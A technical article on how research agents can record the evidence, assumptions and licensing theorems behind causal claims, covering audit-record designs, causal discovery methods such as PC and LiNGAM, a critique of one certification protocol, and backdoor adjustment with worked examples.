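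where the sum runs over the booking times b. With the figures above this is 0.92 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.5 = 0.87. The backing is the proof of the theorem. A rebuttal would be that the receptionists didn't bother to text patients who seemed unreliable. A licence, in other words, is a warrant for a causal claim.

Most arguments outside textbooks state only the claim and the grounds, so somebody has to fill in the warrant. Chang and Chang's format marks each part of an argument as stated by the source, supplied when asked, reconstructed by the evaluator, absent, or contradicted by the source's own statements. These labels matter because a reconstructed warrant improves the evaluator's version of the argument but is not evidence that the original author had one.

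### A minimal record, field by field

Filled in for the dental claim, a minimal record looks like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and population | Texting a patient the day before raises attendance by 5 percentage points compared with no text (95% interval: 3.1 to 6.9). Applies to each patient's latest appointment at this practice in 2025. |
| Licence | The adjustment theorem, with booking time (within two weeks, or earlier) as the adjusting variable |
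| Assumptions | A1: among patients who booked equally early, nothing else influenced both who got a text and who attended. A2: one patient's text did not affect another patient's attendance. |
| Precondition tests and results | Both booking groups contain at least 1,000 patients with a text and 1,000 without: passed. A text cannot change the past, so attendance at the *previous* appointment should not differ: the difference was 0.4 points (−1.5 to 2.3), no sign that A1 fails. |
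| Data and code versions | Bookings file exported on 2 March 2026, with its hash; adjustment script, version 1.4 |
| Who supplied each assumption | A1: the practice manager, on 3 March, after describing how receptionists chose whom to text. A2: the agent's default setting; nobody has confirmed it. |
| Status | Committed on 4 March 2026 |
| What would overturn it | Evidence that receptionists passed over patients for a reason connected with attendance; a randomised trial that finds no effect |

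The first field needs to state the comparison and the population because "reminders work" is too vague to check. A hospital might take it to mean that reminders will work for its own patients, or that texts work better than phone calls. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes a separate field for what a piece of evidence does not establish. This field seems worth adding when other organisations will reuse the claim.

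The record should include test results even when the tests pass, because readers need to know how thoroughly the claim was checked. The test on previous appointments would probably detect receptionists who avoided habitually unreliable patients, but it could easily miss a new problem, such as a bus strike on days when the receptionists were too busy to send texts.

Besides *committed* and *withdrawn*, the status field needs two values for claims the agent has never committed to. A claim is *refused* if the agent looked for a licence and found none, and *undecided* if something is still pending, such as a question to the manager. Without separate values, a reader can't distinguish a claim that failed a test from one nobody has tested.

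Who supplied an assumption affects how much to trust it. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that labels every entry in a research record as coming from the user, suggested by the AI, carried out by the AI, or revised by the user. An AI suggestion keeps that label until the researcher explicitly confirms it. Under this scheme, the practice manager's statement and the agent's default setting would have different labels.

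Leaving out a field can make a rule impossible to check. Suppose the practice adopts a rule that no claim may rest on an assumption that only software has supplied. The dental claim breaks this rule, because nobody has confirmed A2. But without a field for who supplied each assumption, nobody could tell from the records whether this or any other claim broke the rule. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves a simple general version: if the records lack a field that a rule depends on, nobody can decide from them whether the system complied, however many events it logged.

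The record also has to survive changes of mind. Say the manager notices in April that 500 of the patients who got no text had no mobile number on file. Such patients may well attend less often for other reasons, so A1 is in doubt and the agent withdraws the claim. It should add a new version that links to the old one, since overwriting would hide the fact that the practice relied on the claim for a month. (Other conclusions that used the claim may then have to go too.)

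Nian and colleagues rank the protection of records in four levels. At the lowest level, anyone can alter an entry without leaving a trace. The second level allows only additions, the third puts a hash of the previous entry in each new one, and the highest uses digital signatures that outsiders can verify. In their tests, checking each action before it ran and keeping tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, so speed is a poor reason to omit these protections.

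### Measuring the records of a whole report

In their Auditable Autonomous Research standard, Rasheed and colleagues propose four measures of how easily a reader can check a research agent's report. Suppose the dental agent writes a report with ten claims.

*Provenance coverage* is the share of claims that an auditor can trace from the sentence through the reasoning steps to the sources. If seven of ten claims have a complete path, two cite a results file that no recorded run produced, and one cites nothing, coverage is 7/10 = 0.7.

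*Provenance soundness* is the share of citations that support the claim they accompany. A person or a program scores each citation between 0 and 1 for how strongly the source implies the claim, and the citation counts as support if its score exceeds a threshold chosen for the field. If a report contains 12 citations and 9 exceed the threshold, soundness is 9/12 = 0.75.

*Contradiction transparency* is the share of conflicts between sources that the report mentions. If the sources disagree on four points and the report mentions only one, the score is 0.25. *Audit effort* is the average time an expert needs to verify a claim, given the claim, its recorded path and the sources. If four sampled claims take 3, 4, 5 and 20 minutes, the average is 8 minutes.

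These are proposals, and the paper applies them only to a small example. In that example, a report with three claims and four citations scores 0.33 for coverage and 0.25 for soundness, and it mentions none of the conflicts between its sources.

Coverage and soundness can both miss whether a causal claim is justified. The naive 1-point figure and the adjusted 5-point figure both trace back to the bookings file, so either would count towards coverage. Soundness should be a better test, since a table of attendance rates doesn't imply that texts *caused* anything, but a program that scores the match between two pieces of text could easily miss this. Coverage can also be calculated for licences. If four of the ten claims are causal and only one names its licence and assumptions, licence coverage is 1/4, and a reader knows which three to question first.

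### Claims as objects, records as gates

Several designs from 2026 store each claim separately from the running text. Yin, Du and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory argue for this approach in *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026). In their scheme, each claim has an identifier, links to its evidence, a record of where each value came from, and verdicts labelled with the checker and its version. In one example, a draft reports a score of 87.4 but the results table has 84.7. The checker attaches a failed verdict to the claim, and a later draft can correct the number while the faulty version stays in the log. A reviewer could then list all the unsupported claims in a paper instead of reading thousands of logged events.

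Yin and colleagues also store "derives from" and "supports" as different relations, which solves part of the problem with W3C's model. A sentence can derive from an earlier draft even if the data it mentions contradict it. But Yin and colleagues' minimum fields do not include the assumptions that a causal claim needs.

Liu and colleagues propose replacing the scientific paper with a package of files in which every claim has a statement, a status, a pointer to its proof and a description of what would falsify it. An AI reviewer checks that each causal claim comes with an ablation, the switch-off test that Xcientist requires. In tests, AI agents answered 93.7 per cent of questions about a study correctly using such packages, compared with 72.4 per cent using the paper and its code. Their success rate at reproducing results rose from 57.4 to 64.4 per cent. The packages contain much more than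 claim records, so these gains can't be credited to the records alone. The ablation rule would also reject the dental claim, no matter how good the adjustment was.

Queen and colleagues provide some evidence that the form of a record matters. They had the same AI auditors check 50 claims from each of three research agents. The auditors were more accurate with the records of DiscoveryAgent, the team's own system, than with those of the other two.

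Other designs use the record as a gate. The system by Kumar and colleagues exports a manuscript only if the registered evidence adequately supports every statement in it. They use "verified" only for what a program can check, such as whether a file exists or a run produced the stated result, and never for scientific validity. *Agon* (2026) describes EviBound as having two gates. Before an experiment, the system must get approval for the evidence a claim will require. Afterwards, it checks that the run finished and the required files exist.

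Chang and Chang's TRACE restricts the widest range of actions. An agent may not save a memory, approve a plan or update an obligation until it has written a record with a verdict. If the record is incomplete or unreadable, the system must withhold the action. It may also withhold the action after a favourable verdict, since a hospital may want stronger grounds than a newsletter for acting on the same claim.

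For causal claims, TRACE adds fields for the relevant part of the causal graph, the assumptions, alternative explanations, missing evidence, whether the available data determine the effect, and the range of possible values if they don't. Chang and Chang apply the format to the argument that schools should fund music to raise maths scores because pupils who take music lessons score higher in maths. The record splits this argument into three claims with separate verdicts. The claim that music pupils score higher is provisionally acceptable if the data support it. The claim that lessons would *raise* scores gets the verdict "defer", because family income and parental involvement could explain the gap, and the record lists allocating places by lottery as one way to test it. The recommendation to fund music fails because it depends on the unsettled causal claim.

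Of these designs, TRACE comes closest to the minimal record above, but it is still a specification, and Chang and Chang have not yet tested whether agents that use it make better decisions. Language models would fill in many of the fields, and the gates check only whether the entries are consistent with one another, so invented evidence could pass them all.

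## How can a system record what fixed the direction of each arrow?

An algorithm that learns a causal graph from data has a reason for every arrow it draws, but it usually outputs only the graph. Saving the reasons takes little extra work, since the algorithm has already computed them. Making sure that each saved reason fixes the arrow's direction is harder.

### Three arrows and their records

The PC algorithm, which takes its name from Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, is one of the oldest ways to learn a causal graph from data. Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019), in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, demonstrate it on four variables whose true graph is X → Z ← Y and Z → W. The earlier pavement example fits this graph if X is rain, Y is the street-cleaning lorry, Z is wet pavement and W is people slipping. The algorithm gets only the data and works like this:

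1. Draw a line without arrowheads between every pair of variables, which makes six lines.
2. Remove the line between any two variables that are independent. Rain and the lorry are, so their line goes.
3. Remove the line between any two variables that become independent once we know a third. Rain and slips are independent given the state of the pavement, so their line goes, and so does the line between the lorry and slips. Three lines remain, all of them touching wet pavement.
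4. Look for colliders. Rain and the lorry both have a line to wet pavement but none to each other, and they were independent *before* anyone took the pavement into account. If wet pavement had been a link in a chain between them, or their common cause, they would have been associated. So both arrows point into wet pavement.
5. Look for directions that follow from these. If slips caused wet pavement, wet pavement would be a collider between rain and slips, and those two would have been independent from the start. They weren't, so the arrow runs from wet pavement to slips.

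Step 5 is the first of the algorithm's orientation rules: if A → B, B has an undirected line to C, and A and C have no line, then B → C. The usual statement, for example in *Estimating causal effects of time-dependent exposures on a binary endpoint*, has two more. If A → B → C and A has an undirected line to C, then A → C, since the reverse would make a loop. And if A has undirected lines to B, C and D, where C and D both point into B and have no line between them, then A → B. (The reverse would force C and D to point into A as well, and step 4 would already have found that collider.)

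The records for the three arrows could look like this:

| Arrow | What fixed its direction | Tests behind it | Needs "no hidden common cause"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain → wet pavement | Collider step | Rain and lorry independent without conditioning on the pavement | Yes |
| Lorry → wet pavement | Collider step | The same test | Yes |
| Wet pavement → slips | First orientation rule, applied to rain → wet pavement | The same test, and rain independent of slips given the pavement | No |

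The last column differs between the arrow from rain and the arrow to slips. Suppose rain never reached the pavement, and damp air caused both the rain and condensation on the ground. The data would show the same independences, so the arrow from rain needs the assumption that no hidden factor causes both rain and wet pavement. The arrow to slips needs no such assumption, because the tests rule out a hidden factor that causes both wet pavement and slips. If there were one and the pavement had no effect on slips, rain would be independent of slips across all days. If the pavement also had an effect, rain and slips would still be associated among days with the same pavement. A single list of assumptions for the whole graph would not show which arrows depend on which assumptions.

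All three arrows also depend on the Markov and faithfulness conditions, the absence of loops, and correct test results. Test results are often wrong in small samples. Ni (2026) notes in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* that changing the order in which PC processes the variables can change the graph, so the record should include that order.

Tests can also contradict each other. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (Li and Russo, 2026) gives an example in which education and race both affect occupation, and occupation and education affect income. Among 23 test results from simulated data, one correctly found education and race independent. Another wrongly found them independent given occupation, although occupation is a collider. A version of PC accepted both results and left part of the graph undirected. Li and Russo's method ranks the tests by credibility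 and drops the weakest until the rest are consistent. In this example, it recovered the true graph. It also records which assumptions it accepted and rejected. An arrow's record should include the rejected ones, since a reader may disagree about which test to drop.

### Two theorems that can direct a single arrow

Without the lorry in the data, PC would find no collider and would leave the other two lines undirected. Some theorems show that a line can be directed even with only two variables, provided there is a restriction on how the effect depends on its cause.

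#### Linear effects with non-Gaussian noise

*A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery* (Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues, 2006) assumes that the graph has no loops, that each variable is a linear function of its causes plus noise, and that the noise terms are continuous, independent of one another and non-Gaussian (not normally distributed). Independent noise rules out hidden common causes, which would make noise terms depend on each other. The theorem doesn't require faithfulness.

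Suppose X causes Y through the equation Y = X + N, where X and N are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. The residual, which is the part that a regression leaves over, is then independent of the supposed cause only if the regression follows the true direction. Regressing Y on X leaves N as the residual, and N is independent of X. Regressing X on Y gives the best line X = Y/2 and leaves the residual (X − N)/2, which is uncorrelated with Y but not independent of it. When Y is 2, X and N must both be 1, so this residual is 0. When Y is 0, it can be anything from −1 to 1.

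Ni's proof for the general case uses the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. If two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, then every variable that appears in both sums is Gaussian. Let Y = bX + N, where b is not zero and X and N have variances v and w. The backward regression has slope a = bv/(b²v + w), and its residual is

X − aY = (1 − ab)X − aN.

1 − ab equals w/(b²v + w), so neither weight is zero. X and N therefore both appear in Y and in the residual, and the residual can be independent of Y only if X and N are both Gaussian. With two variables, one non-Gaussian term is enough to fix the direction. If both terms are Gaussian, the backward regression fits just as well, as in the earlier two-variable example.

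With more variables, *DirectLiNGAM* (2011) looks for a variable that is independent of the residuals from regressing the others on it. That variable comes first in the causal order. The method then subtracts its influence and repeats the search on what remains.

Shimizu and colleagues describe tests that can expose a violation of their assumptions, but add that observational data can never fully confirm them.

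#### Curved effects with additive noise

*Nonlinear causal discovery with additive noise models* (Hoyer, Janzing and colleagues, 2008) covers models of the form Y = f(X) + N, where f can be almost any function and N is independent of X. Its theorem gives the condition under which a backward model, X = g(Y) + M with M independent of Y, could produce the same data.

Write ξ for the logarithm of X's density and ν for that of the noise. The forward model makes the log density of the pair

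log p(x, y) = ξ(x) + ν(y − f(x)).

A backward model would make it h(y) + m(x − g(y)) for some functions h and m. Differentiating this twice in x gives m″, and differentiating once in x and once in y gives −g′(y)m″. The ratio of the two is −1/g′(y), which doesn't involve x. So a backward model can exist only if the same ratio, computed from the forward model, doesn't involve x either. That ratio is

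[ξ″(x) + f′(x)²ν″ − f″(x)ν′] / [−f′(x)ν″],

where ν′ and ν″ are taken at y − f(x).

Suppose X and N are both Gaussian with variance 1. The ratio becomes [f″(x)(y − f(x)) − 1 − f′(x)²]/f′(x). If f is a straight line, f″ is zero and f′ is constant, so the ratio is constant, a backward model exists, and the direction cannot be determined. With Gaussian variables, this happens only when f is a straight line. For example, if f(x) = x + x³, the ratio contains y multiplied by 6x/(1 + 3x²), which changes with x, so no backward model exists.

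For a given f and noise distribution, the log densities of X that permit a backward model generally lie in a three-dimensional space, while the space of all possible log densities is infinite-dimensional. A backward model would therefore be a rare coincidence. The theorem assumes smooth densities that are never zero.

Hoyer and colleagues turn this into a procedure that does not always return a direction. They fit a curve in each direction and test whether the residuals are independent of the supposed cause. If only one direction passes, they tentatively accept it. If both pass, they cannot determine the direction from the data. If neither passes, the true mechanism is more complex than the model allows.

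For the Old Faithful geyser, the claim "the length of an eruption affects the wait for the next one" passes the test with a p-value of 0.5, and the reverse claim fails with a p-value of about 4 in a billion. At 349 German weather stations, "temperature affects altitude" fails decisively. The correct claim, "altitude affects temperature", has a p-value of 0.017, which would also fail at the 2 per cent threshold that the same paper uses in its simulations. A record should therefore include both p-values and the threshold, as well as the chosen direction.

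In *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014) tested the additive-noise method on 100 real pairs of variables with known causal directions. The method was right 63 per cent of the time, give or take 10 points. These pairs were a favourable case because the researchers assumed they had no hidden common causes or feedback.

#### Why the record must name the exact theorem

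Whether an analyst can tell the direction of an arrow from the same data can depend on which theorem they apply. Hoyer and colleagues give the example Y = −X + N, where X and N both follow the skewed Gumbel distribution. An analyst who assumes linearity can tell that X causes Y, because no linear model fits from Y to X. If the analyst also allows curves, the direction is no longer identifiable, because a curved model from Y to X fits perfectly. A meaningful entry for this arrow would therefore be "resolved by the linear non-Gaussian theorem", since the data don't settle the direction without the assumption of linearity.

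Ni also describes a licence for linear effects with Gaussian noise. If all the noise terms have the same variance, a variable without causes has the smallest variance, because every other variable combines its causes' variation with its own noise. But converting one measurement from metres to centimetres multiplies its variance by 10,000 and can make the noise variances unequal. The system therefore needs to record the units and any rescaling for each arrow with this licence.

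### Uehara's protocol, step by step

Uehara's protocol combines eight such methods and attaches a certificate to every pair of variables it examines.

To find candidate pairs, the protocol tests every pair of variables for dependence, using a test that also detects curved relationships, and discards the pairs that look independent. If it discards a pair by mistake, it can't later direct an arrow between those two variables. It then checks whether other observed variables account for the dependence in each remaining pair. In the pavement example, this check would remove the pair of rain and slips and record the code RESOLVED_MEDIATED.

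Each remaining pair goes through a series of eight methods, which Uehara calls tiers. Most tiers have a precondition test and abstain if it fails.

| Tier | What it assumes | Precondition test |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A linear effect plus independent noise | None |
| L1 | A curved effect plus independent noise | None, but one direction must fit much better |
| LSNM | Noise whose spread changes with the cause | The spread does change, in at least one direction |
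| IGCI | Almost no noise, and a cause whose distribution is unrelated to the shape of the function | At least one variable is non-Gaussian |
| Stein | A curved effect plus independent noise, detected from the slope of the log density | At least one variable is non-Gaussian, and the data are not whole numbers |
| MDL | Describing the cause and then the effect takes less information than the reverse | At least one variable is non-Gaussian |
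| L2 | A linear effect with non-Gaussian noise | None, but the score must pass a threshold |
| PEIT | A curved effect plus noise, followed by a distortion such as a sensor's | At least one variable is non-Gaussian |

PEIT is based on the post-nonlinear model, which includes additive noise as a special case. *On the Identifiability of the Post-Nonlinear Causal Model* (Zhang and Hyvärinen, 2012) shows when the causal direction in that model is identifiable. Uehara invented the PEIT test. Uehara's paper cites itself as the test's source and contains no proof that the test finds the right direction, so an arrow from this tier rests on a method with no theorem behind it.

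If a tier assigns a direction, the pair gets a RESOLVED code and the certificate names the tier. Otherwise the pair gets one of eleven IMPOSSIBLE codes. For example, IMPOSSIBLE_LATENT_LIKELY means neither a straight line nor a curve left independent residuals in either direction, which suggests a hidden common cause. IMPOSSIBLE_NONLINEAR_WEAK means one direction fitted better, but not by enough.

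Only some of these cases, such as the linear Gaussian one, correspond to a proof that the direction can't be determined from the data, so "impossible" is too strong a word for most of them. A weak result might become clear with more data or a better regression method. The code should show which situation applies.

Under the disagreement guard, the protocol withdraws L0's commitment to a direction and marks the pair IMPOSSIBLE if IGCI, Stein or MDL commits to the opposite direction.

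Each IMPOSSIBLE code comes with a question for the expert. For the proteins raf and jnk, the expert learns that both kinds of fit failed in both directions, and has to say whether the link is direct or due to an unmeasured common cause. The expert can answer "forward", "backward" or "absent". The protocol starts with the question whose answer will settle the most other pairs in the worst case. After each answer, it applies orientation rules and re-tests the pairs that are still unsettled.

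**The trace.** At the end, the protocol outputs the graph, the certificates and a trace of every round. Here is the trace for *asia*, a small medical network of eight yes/no variables that researchers often use as a benchmark:

| Round | Committed | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two arrows | L0 |
| 1 | One arrow | First orientation rule |
| 2 | Smoking → bronchitis | Expert |
| 3 | Smoking → lung cancer | Expert |
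| 4 | Bronchitis → breathlessness | Expert |

All six arrows are right, and two of the eight true arrows are missing. But the justification for the two arrows from L0 is invalid. L0 needs noise that is independent of the cause, and yes/no variables can't normally provide it. Suppose a disease affects 10 per cent of non-smokers and 30 per cent of smokers, and we code ill as 1 and healthy as 0. The residual is then −0.1 or 0.9 for a non-smoker and −0.3 or 0.7 for a smoker, so it depends on smoking. Uehara limits the tiers to continuous data and describes the runs on yes/no data as a test of the expert stage alone, yet the trace attributes two arrows to L0. A reader can catch this error because the trace names the ground for each arrow, but couldn't catch it from the graph alone.

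### How often the certificates were right

Uehara's main test on real data uses 853 measurements of 11 signalling proteins from a study by Sachs and co-workers. With only L0, L1 and L2, the protocol assigned nine directions, four of them correctly. Adding Stein gave four more, all correct. With every tier in use, 8 of 13 directions were correct, and the guard then removed one of the wrong ones, leaving 8 correct out of 12.

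Flipping a coin for each pair would get at least eight out of twelve right about one time in five, even if all twelve pairs really have an arrow. This result is therefore weak evidence that the tiers work on real data, and it is close to the 63 per cent that Mooij and colleagues found for additive noise. The four wrong arrows also carry RESOLVED codes, which don't distinguish them from the right ones.

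The protocol did better at abstaining on the returns of ten financial assets. Market-wide movements affect all ten, and the protocol marked all 45 pairs as probably having a hidden common cause, then referred them all to the expert.

#### Tiers that commit outside their territory

Uehara also tested five of the tiers on artificial data, with 40 pairs of each type. The table gives the number of correct directions out of the number committed.

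| Tier | Linear Gaussian | Changing spread | Post-nonlinear | Discrete | Almost no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNM | abstained | 32 of 32 | 0 of 39 | 1 of 3 | abstained |
| IGCI | abstained | abstained | 0 of 40 | abstained | 40 of 40 |
| Stein | 0 of 14 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | abstained | 20 of 20 |
| MDL | abstained | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 12 of 12 | 20 of 20 |
| PEIT | 1 of 1 | 2 of 14 | 13 of 14 | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

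Every tier did well on the data it was designed for. The table contradicts Uehara's claim that the tiers also give no direction on other data. On post-nonlinear data, LSNM, IGCI, Stein and MDL gave a direction a total of 119 times and were wrong every time.

The precondition tests explain much of this. IGCI assumes almost no noise, but its listed test checks only whether a variable is non-Gaussian. Post-nonlinear data are usually non-Gaussian, so the pair passes, and the certificate cites a theorem whose main condition nobody tested. A useful precondition test has to check the assumption that the theorem needs.

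The listed tests also don't match the table. Stein's test requires everything MDL's does, plus non-integer data, so any pair that fails MDL's test should also fail Stein's. Yet on linear Gaussian data, all 40 pairs failed MDL's test, while Stein committed to a direction for 14. Either the program ran different tests from the ones in the paper, or the two rows come from different runs. A reader could tell which if each certificate included the test statistic and its result for that pair.

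The disagreement guard can't catch these errors, contrary to Uehara's claim, because it only withdraws commitments by L0. If IGCI is wrong about a pair, the guard leaves IGCI's commitment in place, and if L0 is right about the same pair, the guard withdraws L0's. A broader guard could withhold any direction that another tier contradicts, but tiers can also fail together. PEIT, the one tier in the table that handles post-nonlinear data well, committed on only 14 of the 40 pairs, so it could not have contradicted another tier on the other 26.

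#### The tier without a precondition

L0 has no precondition test. According to Uehara's list, it "always fires" and commits to the direction whose residual test "rejects more strongly". The second phrase is presumably a slip, since a strong rejection is evidence against a direction.

Even with the slip corrected, the rule is unsound for linear Gaussian pairs. Both directions leave independent residuals, and any difference between the two p-values is due to chance, so a rule that picks the better one chooses at random but cites a theorem for the result. L0 evidently declines to choose in some cases, because a run that included it resolved none of 40 pairs with changing spread, but the paper doesn't give the rule for declining. One remedy would be to let L0 commit only if the residuals are clearly non-Gaussian and only one direction passes.

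#### When the expert doesn't know

Uehara advises experts to answer "don't know" when unsure. The protocol then skips the question but in later steps treats the pair as having no arrow, which can produce false arrows elsewhere.

Suppose stress causes both coffee drinking and poor sleep, and coffee also causes poor sleep. The protocol has directed stress → poor sleep but not the link between coffee and poor sleep, and the expert doesn't know whether stress and coffee are linked. If the protocol treats them as unlinked, the first orientation rule gives poor sleep → coffee, which is backwards. (Uehara's protocol also requires some support from the pairwise tests before it applies a rule, which may prevent the error in some cases.) The record needs "unknown" as a separate value, and a rule that requires the absence of an arrow should not apply when the value is "unknown".

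#### What the 1+K bound counts

Uehara proves that 1 + K questions are enough to recover any graph without loops, where K is the number of variables that affect at least one other. The expert first names these variables, then answers one question about each by listing all its direct effects. The pavement graph has three such variables, so it would take four questions.

The proof is correct but is of little use for understanding learning from data, because an expert who can list every direct effect of every variable already knows the graph. In the runs that confirm the bound, Uehara switched off all eight tiers and looked up the expert's answers in the true graph. The protocol recovered *alarm*, a benchmark with 37 variables and 46 arrows, in 27 questions, and every arrow would have "expert" as its licence. On the protein data, the protocol needed 8 questions without the tiers and 13 with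 them.

The number of questions also depends on what counts as one question. If the expert could list the whole graph in one answer, one question would be enough. A fairer evaluation would count the separate facts the expert has to supply and test what happens when some are wrong. Uehara leaves that test to future work.

### Can a language model's opinion license an arrow?

A language model can answer the same questions as the expert, faster and more cheaply. Researchers disagree about whether its answers should count.

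Zheng, Spirtes and colleagues argue that agents must not supply arrows, directions, prior probabilities or constraints. A model's answer may come from real background knowledge, a common belief in its training text, the wording of the prompt or invention. Once the answer enters the search, nobody can tell from the finished graph which of these produced an arrow. The same applies to small changes an agent might make unasked, such as dropping a variable or lowering a threshold until a hidden variable appears.

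The causal-learn+ platform lets agents summarise data, explain methods and suggest assumptions, while conventional algorithms compute the graph. It stores the agent's suggestions, the user's choices, the algorithm's settings and the resulting graph separately. In one example, the algorithm infers hidden variables from nearly 20,000 responses to a personality questionnaire. The agent may point out that one of these variables resembles conscientiousness, but it must not label the variable as a confirmed trait or add a missing direction.

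Zheng and colleagues don't test whether keeping agents out produces better graphs, and other teams have found that models can help. Li and Russo ask a language model five times which directions are required or forbidden, and keep only the answers it gives all five times. The model receives the variables' names and descriptions but never the data. Its answers can set the direction of a line that the tests left in place, but can't add a new line.

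Li and Russo measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 if a method finds every true arrow and no false ones. To make it unlikely that the model had memorised the answers, they built 54 random graphs out of cause-and-effect statements from the web.

| Variables in the graph | Tests alone | Tests and model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
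| 15 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.36 |

The language model's output improved the results at every graph size, though only slightly in the larger graphs. These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because another language model wrote the variable descriptions after being given the true graph. But the team used small models from 2025, and current ones may do better.

When the model's answers were poor and the tests were good, adding the answers lowered the F1 score by 0.12 on average. The method enforces any direction that the model proposes for a surviving line. If that direction conflicts with the independence tests, the method drops tests until the conflict disappears. A wrong answer can therefore cause the method to drop correct test results. An auditor would want to know which tests the system dropped because of the model's answer.

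Other designs give the model less control. *PRCD-MAP* (2026) treats the model's answers as prior probabilities and learns from the data how much weight to give them. This raised a standard accuracy measure by 0.067 on air-quality data and 0.089 on medical data. In *Causal Ensemble Agent* (2026), the model sets the weight of each statistical method but can't propose or change an arrow. *CAMO* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a system for studying simulated societies, starts with a model's hypotheses and can revise them. Where a direction remains unclear, the system intervenes in the simulation and marks the arrow "simulation-confirmed" if the effects are consistent. The basis for the direction is then an experiment, but it supports a claim about the simulation and not about real people.

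Ding, Ye-Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-by-Step Causality*, go furthest in the other direction and use no data at all. A panel of language-model "experts" votes on up to four types of question about each pair, including whether a hidden common cause exists and which way the arrow points. The system logs every question and vote, and tests each majority by arguing against it. If each of m experts is wrong with probability at most α, and a verdict takes M questions, the probability of a correct verdict is at least

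1 − M × exp(−2m(0.5 − α)²).

With four questions, 50 experts and an error rate of 30 per cent, this is about 93 per cent. But the formula assumes that the experts' errors are roughly independent and that each expert does better than chance. Language models learn from much the same text, so if a false belief is widespread, most of the panel will probably share it. Adding experts would then make the system more confident without making it more accurate. Someone reading the log would see an accurate record of the votes but no sign of this problem.

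Better average accuracy doesn't settle the dispute, because a licence has to justify a particular arrow. A model's opinion seems acceptable as an assumption that somebody supplied, provided the record never presents it as a finding from the data. Suppose tests show that exercise and sleep quality are linked but leave the direction open, and a model says five times out of five that exercise improves sleep. The record could separate the sources like this:

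| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Evidence for a link | Independence test, with its p-value and the data version |
| Source of the direction | Language model: name and version, prompt, five of five answers |
| What the model received | Variable names only |
| Tests dropped because of its answer | None |
| Direction without its answer | Undetermined |
| Human approval | The study's sleep researcher, who cites a randomised trial |

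The last entry should record the person's own grounds for the direction. On a platform that requires approval, a user with no knowledge of sleep could accept whatever the agent suggests, and the record would then show a human decision. If the researcher cites a trial, the trial becomes the licence, and the model only helped to find it. If nobody can cite anything, the direction keeps the model's label, and so does any arrow that an orientation rule derives from it. Otherwise, the record would present the model's opinion as a result of the rule.

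## How can an estimated effect carry the argument that supports it?

An arrow in a causal graph shows only that one thing affects another. Anyone acting on the graph will also want to know how large the effect is and whether it helps or harms. Two analysts can reach opposite answers from the same data, so an estimate is hard to judge without the argument behind it. For the standard methods, this argument is fairly easy to write down because each method depends on a short list of conditions.

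### Two answers from one set of patients

Suppose a clinic refers some of its back-pain patients to physiotherapy. Half the patients have severe pain. Doctors refer 80 per cent of the severe cases and 20 per cent of the mild ones, and the clinic has enough patients for us to ignore chance. These are the recovery rates:

| | Recovered without a referral | Recovered with a referral |
|---|---|---|
| Mild pain | 80% | 90% |
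| Severe pain | 30% | 40% |

Overall, 50 per cent of the referred patients recovered (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 90), compared with 70 per cent of the others (0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 80). The raw difference is −20 percentage points, although referred patients had a recovery rate 10 points higher at each level of severity.

To predict what would happen if the clinic referred everybody, we can start with how the data arise. Let z stand for severity, t for referral and y for recovery. If severity affects both referral and recovery, and referral affects recovery, the probability of any combination is

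P(z, t, y) = P(z) × P(t | z) × P(y | t, z).

Each factor describes one mechanism: how many patients have severe pain, how doctors decide, and how patients recover. Referring everybody replaces the doctors' decision and leaves the other two mechanisms alone. So we delete P(t | z), set t to "referred", and add up over the levels of severity:

P(y | do(t)) = Σ P(y | t, z) × P(z).

The ordinary recovery rate among referred patients is Σ P(y | t, z) × P(z | t), which differs from the adjusted rate only in its weights. Severe cases make up 80 per cent of referred patients but only half of all patients. With the weights for all patients, 65 per cent would recover if the clinic referred everybody (the average of 90 and 40) and 55 per cent if it referred nobody (the average of 80 and 30), so the adjusted effect is +10 points.

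This is *backdoor adjustment*, the theorem behind the dental example. A backdoor path connects the treatment and the outcome and begins with an arrow into the treatment, as in referral ← severity → recovery. The formula works for any set of recorded variables that blocks every backdoor path and contains nothing the treatment affects.

Each of the two numbers can have a certificate:

| Field | Certificate for −20 points | Certificate for +10 points |
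|---|---|---|
| Claim | Referral lowers the recovery rate by 20 points | Referral raises the recovery rate by 10 points |
| Licence | Backdoor adjustment, with nothing to adjust for | Backdoor adjustment for severity |
| Assumption about common causes | Nothing influenced both who got a referral and who recovered | Nothing except severity did, and doctors assessed it before deciding |
| Assumption about interference | One patient's referral did not affect another's recovery | The same |
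| Data | Clinic records, all patients | The same |

The certificates differ in one assumption. If doctors really did take severity into account, the assumption on the left is false.

The figures alone don't show that staff measured severity before the referral. If they had measured it a month afterwards, and physiotherapy had made many patients' pain severe, the figures could be the same, but severity would be a result of the referral. Adjusting for it would then hide the harm, and −20 points would be the right answer. So the certificate should also state when staff measured severity and who confirmed the timing.

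### What the common licences assume

The clinic could estimate the effect in several other ways, each with its own conditions:

| Licence | How the clinic could use it | What it assumes | What data can test | What data cannot test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | Draw lots for referrals | Chance alone decided, and patients who dropped out were like those who stayed | Whether the groups look alike on recorded traits; how many patients ignored their assignment | Whether dropouts differed in unrecorded ways |
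| Backdoor adjustment | Compare patients with equally severe pain | The recorded variables block every backdoor path | Whether each level of severity includes patients with and without a referral | Whether there is an unrecorded common cause |
| Frontdoor adjustment | Record who does daily exercises | Referral works only through the exercises, and no hidden cause links exercising with referral or recovery | Whether referred patients exercise more | Whether referral also helps in some other way |
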